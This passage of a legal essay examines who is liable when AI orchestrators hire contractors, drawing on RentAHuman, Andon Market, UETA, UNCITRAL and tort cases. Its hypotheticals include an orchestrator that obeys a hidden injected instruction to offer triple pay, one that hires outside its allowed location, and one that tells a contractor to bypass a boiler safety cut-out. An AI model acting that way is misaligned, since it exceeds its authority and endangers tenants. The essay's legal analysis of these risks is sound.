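# Delegating work to AI-managed networks of contractors: accountability, control and liability

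## How an AI system assigns work to outside contractors

Contracting out means paying an outside person or firm to do work instead of giving it to one's own employees. Someone has to read each request, identify the kind of job, find a person who can do it, agree a price, explain the job, make sure it gets done and pay for it. In a repair firm, a dispatcher does this. Some businesses now give much of this work to an AI system, which picks the outside worker, sends the instructions and releases the money. When the work goes badly or hurts someone, it is not obvious who is responsible, and most of the law on the question is older than the technology.

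An orchestrator is an AI system that does the dispatcher's work. When a landlord uses one to get a leaking sink fixed, the landlord is the client, the party that hands over its work. The network operator is the company that runs the orchestrator and deals with the contractors, though sometimes the client does this itself. The developer is the company that makes the orchestrator or the AI model inside it. The plumber is the contractor, an outside person or firm that performs the task and is not formally an employee of the client or the operator. The operator may have found the plumber on a marketplace, a website or interface where contractors advertise and customers book and pay them. The delegation chain is the whole series of hand-overs, from landlord to operator to orchestrator to plumber and on to anyone the plumber brings in.

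The tenant whose sink leaks is not part of that chain. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) distinguish people like the tenant from the users and institutions that delegate the work. Such people live with the consequences without having delegated anything, so Zhu and Cai believe they need their own ways to be notified, object and obtain a remedy.

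### One job, step by step

Suppose the tenant writes that there is water under the kitchen sink. The orchestrator first turns the message into one or more tasks, each with a description, a place, a deadline and a trade. At this stage, a human dispatcher used to decide which trade the job needed, how urgent it was and whether it would take one visit or two, and often rang the tenant back for missing details. If the task reads "replace tap washer" but a pipe has split, the tenant can get the wrong repair even if every later step goes perfectly.

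The orchestrator then matches the task to a contractor by comparing its requirements with each contractor's recorded trade, distance, price, free hours, past ratings and licences. Software has an advantage at this step because it can compare 200 people in a second, while a busy dispatcher tends to ring the same six. But a dispatcher also judges who is good enough, using knowledge that no database holds, such as which plumber has been doing careless work since the spring or whose insurance is about to run out. The orchestrator has only its records, which may be out of date.

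The orchestrator then offers the contractor a price and a time, and the contractor accepts or declines. A dispatcher used to decide the maximum price, whether to negotiate and, less visibly, whether to commit the company at all.

Once the plumber accepted a job, the dispatcher judged which details to pass on, for example that the stopcock was behind the washing machine, the tenant was deaf, and the boiler should be left alone. An orchestrator can send far longer instructions just as easily, but it can pass on only what somebody has told it. It can monitor the job through messages, arrival times and location data. Beyond such monitoring, the dispatcher judged when silence meant trouble and decided whether to send a second person.

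When a plumber reports that a job is done, a human dispatcher or supervisor can decide whether a photo is enough or whether to call the tenant or send an inspector. An AI orchestrator usually has to rely on what the contractor uploads. Zhu and Cai argue that a proper check compares the observed state of the world with the original objective, and that asking the same model whether it succeeded is no substitute. A photo of a dry cupboard taken five minutes after the repair only partly meets that standard.

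Payment is the last step. A human dispatcher who doubts the work could delay payment for a week or pay only half. An AI orchestrator that pays as soon as its own check passes makes accepting the work and paying for it a single decision. If the check is wrong, the orchestrator has also lost the easiest way to get the contractor to come back.

It is uncertain how reliably current systems can do all this. Zhu and Cai, whose review runs to the end of August 2026, found better evidence for the growing range of things AI agents can act on than for agents finishing jobs robustly, recovering from errors, staying within their authority or submitting to independent checks. They describe this as an asymmetry in the evidence they examined and do not deny that the models have improved. They also point to tests on service tasks in which a system that sometimes completes a task does much worse when it has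 to succeed on every repetition. The repeated test is the relevant one for a landlord, because an orchestrator that handles 99 jobs in 100 correctly still gets ten wrong in every thousand.

### RentAHuman

The clearest real example of a marketplace whose customers are software is RentAHuman, which Alex Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched on 1 February 2026. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) describes how a booking works. A software developer connects an AI agent to the site's programming interface, a fixed set of commands that one program can send to another. The agent searches the directory by location and hourly rate. If one person stands out, the agent messages them. Otherwise it posts a "bounty", an open task with instructions, and chooses among the people who apply. The site, which takes a cut, holds the money in escrow during the job so that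 neither side can access it. The worker uploads proof, typically a photo with a time stamp or location tag, and the site releases the payment automatically once the agent accepts it.

The jobs on RentAHuman are mostly small. *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (JURIST, 2026) lists examples such as confirming that a shop is at its stated address, posing for a photo with a street sign, recording an hour of everyday life on video, and watering a tree that seems to need it. None of these needs a licence, and if the worker does one badly, the customer loses a few dollars. RentAHuman's experience is therefore not evidence about skilled trades, such as work on gas boilers.

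RentAHuman's number of profiles is also a poor measure of how much work gets done through it. In early December 2026 the site advertised more than 787,000 profiles from over 100 countries. A profile shows only that someone has filled in a form, and the home page doesn't give the number of completed jobs. Becher's figures from March 2026 were more than 590,000 registered workers, 11,300 active bounties and, by Tani's count, more than 5,500 completed jobs, or about one for every 107 profiles. Some people with profiles may not be able to take paid tasks. The lawyer in JURIST signed up from Iran and learned during registration that bounties were not available there. Growth has also slowed. The site claimed 776,000 sign-ups in July, about 186,000 more than Becher reported some four months earlier, but it has added only about 11,000 since.

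It is unclear how much of the hiring on RentAHuman is done by software. Becher recounts that Reece Rogers, a journalist at Wired, cut the asking price to $5 an hour and heard nothing from the agents. When Rogers did get some contact, people were closely steering the supposedly autonomous bots to promote their own AI startups. Meanwhile, Liteplo and Tani were sorting out payment errors by hand. On the home page, customers can now pick a worker themselves "or let your AI agent make the match", and are asked to review the proof before they approve it. An AI agent may therefore have run a finished job from start to end, or one person may have hired another through the website.

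### Andon Market

In the second arrangement, a single company is both client and network operator. Andon Labs, a startup that tests whether AI agents can run real businesses, opened a shop called Andon Market in San Francisco on 10 April 2026. Its founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave a debit card to an AI agent, Luna, with the goal of turning a profit. *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (The Star, 2026, reprinted from The New York Times) gives these figures. At the time, Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows that by December the shop's kiosk displayed the name of a much newer model, Claude Fable 5.2.

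Luna found painters on the review site Yelp, instructed them by phone and paid them afterwards, according to Andon Labs' launch post, which blooloop's *Andon Market* quotes. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reported that Luna also commissioned a muralist. To recruit shop staff, it posted listings on the job site Indeed and held interviews with the camera off. Felix Johnson, one of its recruits, told The New York Times that Luna checks in often over the messaging service Slack and keeps a kind tone. Johnson earned $24 an hour without health benefits.

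The recruiting looked similar, but the painters were outside contractors, while the shop staff are legally employees. Andon Labs, not Luna, is the staff's formal employer, and they have guaranteed pay and full legal protections (Fortune, 2026).

Luna does not decide everything. Petersson told USA Today that the founders had to sign the lease but that the agent otherwise had "full autonomy". But Moneywise, which carried the remark, also reported that Andon Labs' operations team still approves significant purchases. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that when Luna recommended in August that the shop dismiss an employee, people reviewed the decision and carried it out. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's blog, Luna wrote that any failure would be its own and denied that a team of engineers was secretly controlling it.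 The lease and the purchase approvals suggest that Andon Labs keeps some control, and they are better evidence than an AI system's statements about its own independence, which are poor evidence of it.

Luna scheduled nobody for opening day, SFist (2026) reported. Later in April it muddled the staff rota so badly that the shop closed for three days. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and listed them as merchandise, and it kept buying candles. By late April the shop had lost $13,000. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that before the August dismissal, somebody had to remind Luna of a policy it had written itself.

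Nobody got hurt, and the shop has since moved to a stronger model, so the errors in April may be a poor guide to what Luna does now. The founders were impressed with the employee handbook Luna wrote, but less impressed with its memory. In April it lost track of simple facts, such as who was due in or what the seat covers were for, and the expiry date on a tradesperson's certificate is the same kind of fact.

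### Five legal terms

Liability is a legal duty to pay for a loss or remedy it in some other way. With five more terms, a reader can follow most arguments about who has that duty.

A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. One side makes an offer, the other accepts, and each then owes the other what it promised. In the sink example, the landlord has a contract with the network operator, and the operator normally has a separate one with the plumber. Marketplaces tend to avoid becoming parties to the contract between client and worker. Under OpenTrain's *Terms of Service*, for instance, OpenTrain is not a party to that contract unless a separate written agreement makes it one.

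Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone who was owed that care. It does not require a contract, so a tenant can sue a plumber whom the tenant never hired. But a plumber who floods the kitchen despite doing everything a careful plumber would do has not been negligent.

An independent contractor runs their own business and agrees to deliver a piece of work, with a good deal of freedom over how to do it, while an employee works under the employer's direction. Companies that deal with large numbers of outside workers usually state in their terms that the workers are independent contractors. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement*, which governs a marketplace for small tasks, classifies each worker this way and rules out employment by either the customer or the marketplace. A court may consider how the parties actually worked together as well as what the terms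 say.

Whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor matters because of vicarious liability, which is liability for another person's wrong without any fault of one's own. Employers are generally liable in this way for their employees but not for independent contractors. For example, if a delivery driver on the payroll carelessly knocks down a cyclist, the employer pays, even if it chose and trained the driver well.

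An indemnity is a promise in a contract to cover another party's loss. Under Figure Eight's *Terms of Service*, written for a crowd-work site, users promise to cover claims against the company that arise because the user broke a law or violated someone else's rights. An indemnity only shifts the cost between the parties to the contract, so an injured outsider can still sue whoever was originally liable. It also protects the other party only up to the amount that the person who made the promise can pay.

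### The boiler case

In a hypothetical case, a housing association (a non-profit landlord) passes 1,000 repairs a month to a network operator. The operator has 200 contractors, who each do an average of five jobs a month. An orchestrator supplied by an outside developer assigns the jobs, checks the work and pays the contractors.

A tenant reports a faulty boiler. The orchestrator sends a contractor whose certificate to work on gas appliances has lapsed. The contractor does the repair and uploads a photo. The orchestrator checks the photo and approves the work. The boiler then injures the tenant, causing them a $2 million loss.

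Four errors are possible, and the facts so far do not settle which of them occurred.

The task description may have been wrong. Perhaps the tenant wrote that there was no hot water and the boiler smelled odd, but the orchestrator created a general plumbing task that didn't mention gas. If so, nothing in the description would have triggered a check for a gas certificate at the matching step.

The description may instead have been right, and the failure may have been in the matching. The operator's records may have included the certificate's expiry date, but the orchestrator did not use it. The records may also have been out of date, because the contractor never sent the new date or because nobody at the operator asked for it. Different parties are at fault in each case, although the result looks the same to the tenant.

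The third possible error is in the workmanship. A lapsed certificate does not cause an injury by itself, since a contractor who missed a renewal by two weeks may still be competent, and one with a valid certificate can still refit a flue badly. So even if the orchestrator should never have sent this person, it remains an open question whether a properly certified contractor would have done the job any better.

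The final check relied on a photo, which can show that the cover is back on the boiler and the pilot light is burning, but cannot show carbon monoxide. Requiring a gas reading or a visit from a second engineer might have led someone to shut the boiler down before it hurt anyone.

The errors can also occur together, and three of the four are in steps that a human dispatcher or supervisor used to handle. A dispatcher who overlooks an expiry date sends the wrong person to a single boiler, but if the orchestrator's matching step ignores expiry dates altogether, the same mistake can recur on every gas job that month. The injured tenant may be only the first case discovered.

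## Whose act it is when an AI hires someone

Suppose the plumber fixes the leaking sink and nobody pays. The orchestrator made the offer, agreed the price and sent the address, but an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot own money, owe wages or be sued. The plumber has to sue a person or a company, and will succeed only if a court treats the orchestrator's offer as the defendant's own, a step lawyers call attribution.

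Attribution comes first because every later claim must have a defendant. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission that drafts model rules for international trade, separates attribution from liability in the guide to its *Model Law on Automated Contracting*. Attribution identifies the person behind a system's output, and other rules determine what that person owes, if anything. For example, a court could find that the network operator hired a plumber but reduce the amount the operator owes because the repaired sink still leaks.

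### Who is on the other side of the contract

When an AI agent hires someone on RentAHuman, the hiring could be the act of the developer that built the agent, the company that owns the account, or the platform, according to JURIST. In a repair network, it could also be the act of the network operator.

When an AI hires someone, the account holder is usually the strongest candidate for the person whose act it is. UNCITRAL's guide bases attribution on who has the strongest link to the action. The relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, what the contract was for, and what is normal in the trade. An account holder that switches the system on, supplies the money and receives the work has most of these links. When Luna hired painters for Andon Market, Andon Labs had supplied the bank account and owned the shop.

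When a network operator is in the middle, the same factors can point to different companies. In the boiler case, the operator deployed the orchestrator and controls its settings, but the housing association gets the repaired boiler. The contractors' contracts are with the operator if it hires them in its own name, or with the association if it hires them on the association's behalf. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* raises the similar possibility that a company running purchasing agents for customers may itself be the customer's legal agent, depending on the terms and on how the customer set the system up. Agency law easily fits the relationship between client and operator, since both are legal persons.

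The developer has a weaker link to the hiring because it usually doesn't know that a particular sink is leaking and doesn't receive the repair. Developers also try to use contracts to disclaim responsibility for what their products do. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* describes terms for early AI devices that did this and also made users indemnify the developer. The plumber never agreed to those terms, so they cannot take away the plumber's rights.

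A software supplier can still be liable for other reasons. In Mobley v. Workday, which the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit discusses, a US federal court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday, a supplier of applicant-screening tools, acted as an agent of the employers using them. That theory could make Workday liable for discrimination, but it would not make Workday the employer of anyone the tools helped to select.

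A marketplace whose terms exclude it from the contract for the job may still have to keep its own promises, such as a promise to pass on money it is holding. A claim based on such a promise is separate from a claim for the price of the job.

### Treating the orchestrator as a tool

Courts have two main ways to attribute an AI system's offer to a person. The simpler one is to treat the system as a tool, so its messages bind whoever uses it, much as a letter binds the company whose machine printed it.

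The main US example is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted. Under section 14, which the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* reproduces as state law, two "electronic agents" (programs that act without a person reviewing each step) can form a contract without any human knowing about it. An electronic agent can also form one with an individual, such as a plumber who taps "accept" on an orchestrator's offer. Under UETA's official comments, the program is a tool, and the necessary intention comes from programming and using it. The plumber therefore doesn't have to prove that a manager meant to make this particular offer.

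E-SIGN, the federal statute on electronic signatures, protects contracts made by electronic agents so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", but it doesn't explain how to establish attribution. The law firm Baker McKenzie reads this as leaving courts room to decide when attribution is appropriate.

UNCITRAL's Model Law has a fuller rule. The parties can agree on their own procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they have not, Article 7 attributes an action to the person who uses the system to carry it out, and an unexpected outcome does not by itself prevent attribution. The rule also covers systems whose outputs vary unpredictably, which matters for AI. The UN General Assembly recommended the Model Law to governments in December 2024, but it has legal force only where a legislature enacts it.

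Proskauer points out that UETA's reliance on "programming and use" has a weakness, because the programmer and the user may be different people with different interests. A developer could, for example, build an agent that favours the developer's commercial partners. If an orchestrator preferred one plumbing chain for that reason, the operator might be bound by contracts that served the developer's interests more than its own. Proskauer doubts that such a conflict would shift responsibility for the transaction to the developer, though a more serious one could raise harder questions. If responsibility stayed with the operator, the plumbing chain could enforce its contract against the operator, which would have to pursue the developer separately.

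### Borrowing from the law of agency

The alternative is to treat the orchestrator somewhat like a human representative. In agency law, an agent acts on behalf of a principal and under the principal's control. The agent must also consent to the role, according to the definition Frankfurt Kurnit takes from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US case law. Software cannot give legal consent, so a court would be applying agency rules by analogy.

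Actual authority is what the principal has allowed the agent to do. For an orchestrator, the evidence might be a written instruction, a spending cap or a permission setting. Authority can also be implied, for instance if the operator has let the system book emergency night visits for months without objecting.

Apparent authority depends on what the other side could reasonably believe because of the principal's own words or conduct. The operator can create it by presenting the orchestrator to contractors as its normal booking system, but a message from the orchestrator saying "I am authorised to pay you $400" is not enough by itself. If the orchestrator had no authority at the time, the operator can still ratify the deal by knowingly accepting the benefit afterwards.

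For most jobs the two approaches give the same answer. They differ when the orchestrator exceeds a limit that the contractor cannot see. If the system is treated as a tool, the contract binds the operator unless the operator has another defence, such as mistake. Under agency rules, the contract does not bind the operator unless the contractor can show apparent authority or ratification. A plumber who has never dealt with the operator may find that difficult.

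The contractor also has nobody to sue in place of the operator. Proskauer notes that an AI tool cannot be personally liable, as a rogue human agent sometimes can. A contractor might still recover the value of work that the operator kept, but that claim is less certain than one for an agreed price. The operator can set and test the orchestrator's limits, which the contractor usually can't see. Treating the orchestrator as a tool therefore seems the better starting point for offers of work.

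### What courts and legislatures have decided

The best-known decision comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. In November 2022, after their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that customers could not claim the fare after travelling. Moffatt bought two flights, applied within the 90 days and got no refund.

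In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers (2024) took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers called that "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot was only part of the airline's website. Moffatt won 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

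The decision is narrower than its reputation suggests. Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement on which somebody reasonably relied, and did not have to decide whether the chatbot could bind Air Canada to a contract at a lower fare. The airline also argued its case poorly, never explaining why it should not be liable for the chatbot and relying on contract terms it failed to produce. The ruling does not bind courts in the US or UK, though its reasoning should apply easily to an orchestrator's statements. If an orchestrator wrongly tells a plumber that the gas is off, there seems little reason for the operator to be less liable than if a human dispatcher had made the same mistake.

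California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since 1 January 2026, bars the defense that an AI acted autonomously. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

Subdivision (c) lets defendants keep "any other affirmative defense", including evidence about causation, foreseeability, or the comparative fault of other people or companies. An analysis from the California Legislature records that Senate amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified the bill's effect on defences and evidence. The statute's wording is general enough to cover a repair network, although it was not a response to AI hiring in particular. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, gave the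 example of AI that had coaxed children into self-harm.

If the boiler injury happened in California, the operator could not defend itself by arguing that the orchestrator chose the uncertified contractor on its own. It could still argue that the lapsed certificate did not cause the injury, or that the contractor was mostly to blame. The tenant would still have to prove negligence or some other legal wrong, because the section removes a defence but does not create a new right to sue.

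Later federal measures deal mainly with computer access. Baker McKenzie reports that a June 2026 executive order directed the Justice Department to prioritise cases of AI-enabled hacking, including the use of AI agents to access data unlawfully. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners have issued guidance recommending human oversight, limited system access, logs and clear accountability. These measures do not determine who is party to a contract, though a good log would help prove whose system made an offer.

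A case about shopping may affect hiring more directly. Frankfurt Kurnit reports that in March 2026 a federal court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity's AI shopping agent. The agent had permission from the customers whose accounts it used, but not from Amazon. The injunction is on hold during an appeal. If Amazon's argument prevails, an orchestrator with its client's full authority could still, in effect, be trespassing when it uses a marketplace that forbids AI agents.

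The main guidance in England and Wales is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement that Lavy, Munden and colleagues wrote for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the taskforce concluded that a business cannot escape responsibility for false information just because a chatbot produced it, and that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the taskforce expects existing contract and tort principles to cover most cases. The statement covers only non-deliberate harm. It does not bind courts, as Pinsent Masons noted of the draft.

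### Contract, fault and criminal intent

An operator can be party to a contract that nobody there knew about, but being at fault usually requires more than that. Suppose an orchestrator, trying to meet a deadline, tells a contractor to bypass a boiler's safety cut-out, and nobody at the operator wrote or saw the message.

For contract purposes, the message is probably the operator's instruction. The operator could hardly refuse to pay just because the contractor followed that instruction, although it might have other grounds, such as the work being illegal.

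A negligence claim would depend partly on whether the operator should have foreseen this kind of harm, though a court would not normally require it to have predicted the exact words. A company that lets a language model give instructions about gas appliances can foresee that some of them may be dangerous, so it would be a weak defence that nobody read the message. The operator would have a stronger defence if it had tested the system thoroughly and blocked instructions about safety devices, but this one still got through for a reason nobody could have anticipated.

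Criminal liability is harder to establish because it generally requires intent, knowledge or recklessness. A lawyer writing in JURIST argues that generative AI creates a new gap, because an agent given a broad goal can produce an unlawful instruction that the person who deployed it did not write or review and could not have predicted. Attributing the instruction to the operator does not close this gap, since it does not show that anyone at the operator had a guilty mind.

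UNCITRAL faced a milder version of the problem in contract law, where some rules depend on what a party knew or intended. Its drafters considered a rule for determining a person's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which it went into operation. They omitted it because legal requirements vary so much, and left judges to identify the relevant facts.

The gap in criminal liability is probably smaller than JURIST's argument suggests. A user who gives an agent an unlawful goal already has the intent, even if the agent works out the details and splits the work among people who cannot see the whole plan. An operator that knows its orchestrator has given dangerous instructions before, and keeps using it unchanged, may be reckless. Some regulatory offences require no intent. But if an orchestrator gives a dangerous instruction for the first time and nobody foresaw it,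 possibly nobody is guilty of a serious crime. Whether that leaves a gap in moral responsibility is a separate question.

### Four hard cases

Suppose an operator caps tap repairs at $200, but its orchestrator offers a plumber $400 and the plumber accepts. Under UETA the offer is probably the operator's, since the cap was private. UETA lets an individual undo some mistakes, but only those the individual makes while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes this right more broadly, as letting people avoid transactions made by AI agents if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error. The statutory right could help a plumber who selects the wrong job, but an operator whose own system made the error must rely on the general law of mistake.

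The Model Law's optional Article 8 would release the operator only if it could not reasonably have expected the offer and the plumber knew or should have known that the operator did not expect it. An offer of $400 on a Sunday night looks like an emergency rate, so the plumber could probably hold the operator to it. Holding the operator to an offer of $40,000 would be harder. Under agency rules, a plumber with a year of paid bookings from the same system has a good argument for apparent authority, while a stranger has a weaker one. A manager who notices the price and lets the work go ahead may ratify the contract. If the orchestrator approves and pays automatically, it is less clear that anyone has knowingly accepted the contract.

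Suppose a London operator tells its orchestrator to hire only in the UK, but the orchestrator hires someone in Spain to answer tenants' calls. The limit on location was hidden from the contractor, much like the limit on price, so the operator is probably still bound by the contract. Under Article 10 of the Model Law, using an automated system does not by itself excuse a party from the consequences of breaking a legal rule. If Spanish employment or tax law applies, the operator cannot avoid it by blaming the software.

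But attribution does not determine whether Spanish law applies or whether the contract is valid. The Model Law removes only the objection that no human reviewed the deal, so a contract that breaks sanctions or work-permit rules could still be invalid. AAA-ICDR's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, which introduces a paper by Bridget McCormack and David Hoffman, lists jurisdiction among the things nobody may be able to explain after an agent makes a deal. Checking the worker's location before making an offer would avoid much of this trouble.

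The operator has its strongest argument for escaping the contract when its account is hijacked. If a thief steals the password and uses the orchestrator to book 30 people to clear a warehouse, the person using the system for that purpose is the thief. But Article 7 does not cover authentication, the proof of who sent a message. UNCITRAL's guide notes that an older model law sometimes lets a recipient rely on a message even after it turns out that an unauthorised person sent it. Under UETA, the workers would have to show that the booking was the operator's act, and either side could use security records as evidence. Agency law does little to help the workers unless the operator itself did something that made the thief look authorised.

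The answer changes if nobody steals the account but an outsider plants a hidden instruction in a message that the orchestrator reads. The operator is still using the system, so if the instruction leads to an offer of triple pay, that offer is probably the operator's own. Article 8 covers interference by third parties, but again only where the worker knew or should have known that something was wrong. An honest worker could enforce the offer, unlike one who planted the instruction.

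In the last case, the operator's orchestrator hires a second company's agent to handle a flooded basement, and that agent hires a person with a pump. Section 14 of UETA lets the two systems form a contract without human review. The simplest reading is that there are two contracts, one between the companies and one between the second company and the worker. If the second company goes bankrupt, the worker cannot simply demand payment from the operator.

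The worker might have a contract with the operator if the second company was acting on its behalf. UNCITRAL leaves this question to agency law, because the person to whom Article 7 attributes an action may be using the system for somebody else. Frankfurt Kurnit expects responsibility to become more complex as companies chain together agents from different suppliers. Better records would help, and the Future of Privacy Forum describes protocols that tell third parties how much authority an agent has, along with logs of what it did and why. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) proposes standard terms for businesses, although the European Law Institute had not approved the May draft. An agreement between the two companies would be of limited use to a worker who doesn't know the operator exists.

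### The personless corporation

All these rules assume that a person or company is behind the system. The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen questioned whether a company needs any people behind it in the 1986 book *Rights, Persons, and Organizations*. As JURIST recounts it, Dan-Cohen imagined a company that replaces its workers with machines, hands its decisions to computers and finally buys back all its shares. Outsiders would barely notice the change. Dan-Cohen argued that corporate law did not prevent this and that the company's legal status would hardly change.

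The obvious reply is that somebody still owns the account, and for current systems it is a good one. RentAHuman uses ordinary card and bank transfers, and Andon Labs' founders had to sign the shop's lease themselves. Even Dan-Cohen's imaginary company would own its account, and a plumber could sue it by name, because a corporation is a legal person whether or not any humans work there.

But winning the case might not be worth much. A company with no people may also have no money, and it would have no director to question and no shareholder with a reason to fix the problem. A business could get much of the same protection today by putting its AI agent's account in the name of a nearly empty subsidiary. JURIST takes from Dan-Cohen the lesson that the law should look at who actually has control, whatever the paperwork says. UNCITRAL's factors leave some room for this because they include control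 and benefit as well as deployment. If the parent company set the spending limits and received the repairs, the plumber could at least argue that the parent was the real user of the system.

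## Control over contractors and liability for their wrongs

If a plumber hired by a network operator carelessly floods the flat below, whether the operator has to pay usually depends on how much control it had over the work. Proof that it hired the plumber is not enough by itself. Control can mean at least three things.

Control can mean a legal right to tell the contractor how to do the job, even if the company never uses it. In Malloy v. Fong (1951), the California Supreme Court held that this right was enough to create an agency relationship even if nobody supervised the work, as Shay and Nagle (2025) explain in *Getting beyond the small, underinsured delivery contractor*, a guide for lawyers who represent injured people.

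Control can also mean actual influence over the work. If an orchestrator gives its best-paid jobs to the plumbers who finish fastest, every plumber has a reason to hurry, even though their contracts let them choose how to do the work.

Control can also mean the ability to stop or correct the work, which requires noticing a problem in time and having a way to intervene. In November 2023 Jaylynn Dean's Uber driver in Arizona stopped a trip early and, as a jury later accepted, sexually assaulted her. Uber's system detected the early stop and messaged Dean to ask whether she was OK, but she didn't see the message, according to Courthouse News' *Uber liable for sexual assault by driver*. Uber removed the driver after Dean's report, which could protect later passengers but not her.

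Courts look mostly at whether an operator had the right to direct the work, but preventing an injury depends more on influence and the ability to intervene. For example, an operator may have the right to tell a gas engineer how to refit a flue but have no way of seeing that the engineer did it wrong.

### The general rule

A hirer is not usually liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, but this rule depends on the hirer's lack of control over the work. The Ninth Circuit's *Independent Contractor*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western US, applies the rule where the hirer neither controls nor has a right to control the "manner and means" of the work. The rule does not cover non-delegable duties, which a hirer cannot pass on to a contractor.

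The Illinois Supreme Court justified the rule on the practical ground that a hirer does not control the details of the contractor's work and so "is not in a good position to prevent negligent performance" (quoted in Holland, 2017). This reasoning applies fairly well to a landlord who calls a plumber, but less well to an operator whose orchestrator receives the contractor's location, messages and photos and could require a gas reading before releasing payment.

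English law has a similar rule. In Barclays Bank v Various Claimants (2020), 126 people alleged that a doctor, Gordon Bates, had assaulted them during medical examinations that the bank required of job applicants. The bank arranged the appointments and supplied the report form, but Bates charged a fee for each report, could refuse an examination and had plenty of other work. The UK Supreme Court asked whether the relationship was "akin to employment" or whether Bates was in business independently. It decided he was independent, so the bank was not vicariously liable. An orchestrator that books appointments and sends out forms does roughly what the bank did, and under this decision that would not be enough to make its operator vicariously liable for a plumber's wrongs.

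### Exceptions that depend on control

A company may in substance be the employer of someone it calls a contractor. Under section 7.07 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a worker is an employee if the company controls, or has the right to control, the manner and means of the work. In a delivery case, Shay and Nagle would look at facts such as who sets the routes, time windows, pace, clothing and paperwork, and who can discipline the driver. An orchestrator could easily set most of these for a repair network.

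Detailed standards do not always make a company liable, though. In Patterson v. Domino's Pizza (2014), an employee of a franchised shop accused a supervisor there of sexual harassment. The California Supreme Court held that Domino's was not vicariously liable, because the franchise owner managed the staff day to day. A network operator that prescribed uniforms and response times but left contractors to run their own jobs could make a similar argument.

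The next exception, retained control, applies to genuine independent contractors. Under section 414 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the equivalent summary of US case law on injuries, a hirer that "retains the control of any part of the work" is liable for harm that it causes by failing to use that control with reasonable care. Because this liability is for the hirer's own carelessness, an operator that used its control carefully has a defence, which it would not have against vicarious liability.

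How much control a hirer must retain to be liable varies by state. The official commentary to section 414 treats a general right to stop the work, inspect it or receive reports as too little. According to Esposito's *A Court's Silence Broken*, Illinois adopted the section in 1965 but did not explain it until Carney v. Union Pacific (2016), a case about a worksite accident. Esposito traces the general rule against liability to the hirer's lack of control over the "operative details" of the work. Reed (2025) reports that even a general contractor that federal safety rules class as a "controlling employer" does not necessarily have enough control under Illinois law. IADC's *Liability for Injuries to Subcontractors* quotes a court that rejected a claim against the company Texasgulf because "merely taking steps to see that the contractor carries out his agreement" does not create liability. Texas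 courts have been less protective of hirers. In Redinger v. Living, Inc. (1985), the hirer had enough control because it could decide the order of the work and forbid dangerous methods, powers that many orchestrators would also have.

The last exception is apparent agency. Under section 429 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a company can be liable for a contractor's negligence if the person receiving the service reasonably believed that the company or its employees were providing it. A tenant could rely on this exception if she assumed that the engineer at the door worked for the company named in the appointment message, much as the plumber discussed earlier relied on apparent authority to enforce a contract.

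In a non-precedential decision, the Ninth Circuit (2024) upheld the dismissal of a passenger's apparent agency claims against Uber after an attacker posed as an authorised Uber driver. An operator would therefore have a good defence if a burglar wearing its jacket knocked on a tenant's door, at least if the operator had done nothing to make the burglar look genuine.

### Amazon's delivery contractors

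Amazon's delivery network offers the closest evidence on contractors whose work is directed by software. Amazon hires small companies, which it calls delivery service partners, to employ the drivers. Its contract required the partners to supply data on drivers' location, speed and movement, and Amazon could change its policies without their agreement. Its rules also covered clean teeth and fingernails. Insurance Journal gives these details from earlier reporting by Bloomberg.

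Bradfield v. Amazon Logistics arose from a 2022 crash in Georgia, in which a delivery van struck an eight-year-old boy on a small electric bike and dragged him 21 feet. He suffered a broken pelvis and a severe leg injury that required several operations. The driver worked for Fly Fella Logistics, an Amazon partner. Amazon argued that Fly Fella was an independent business, that the driver had looked both ways and could not reasonably have seen the child, and that the boy's father and a neighbour had failed to supervise him.

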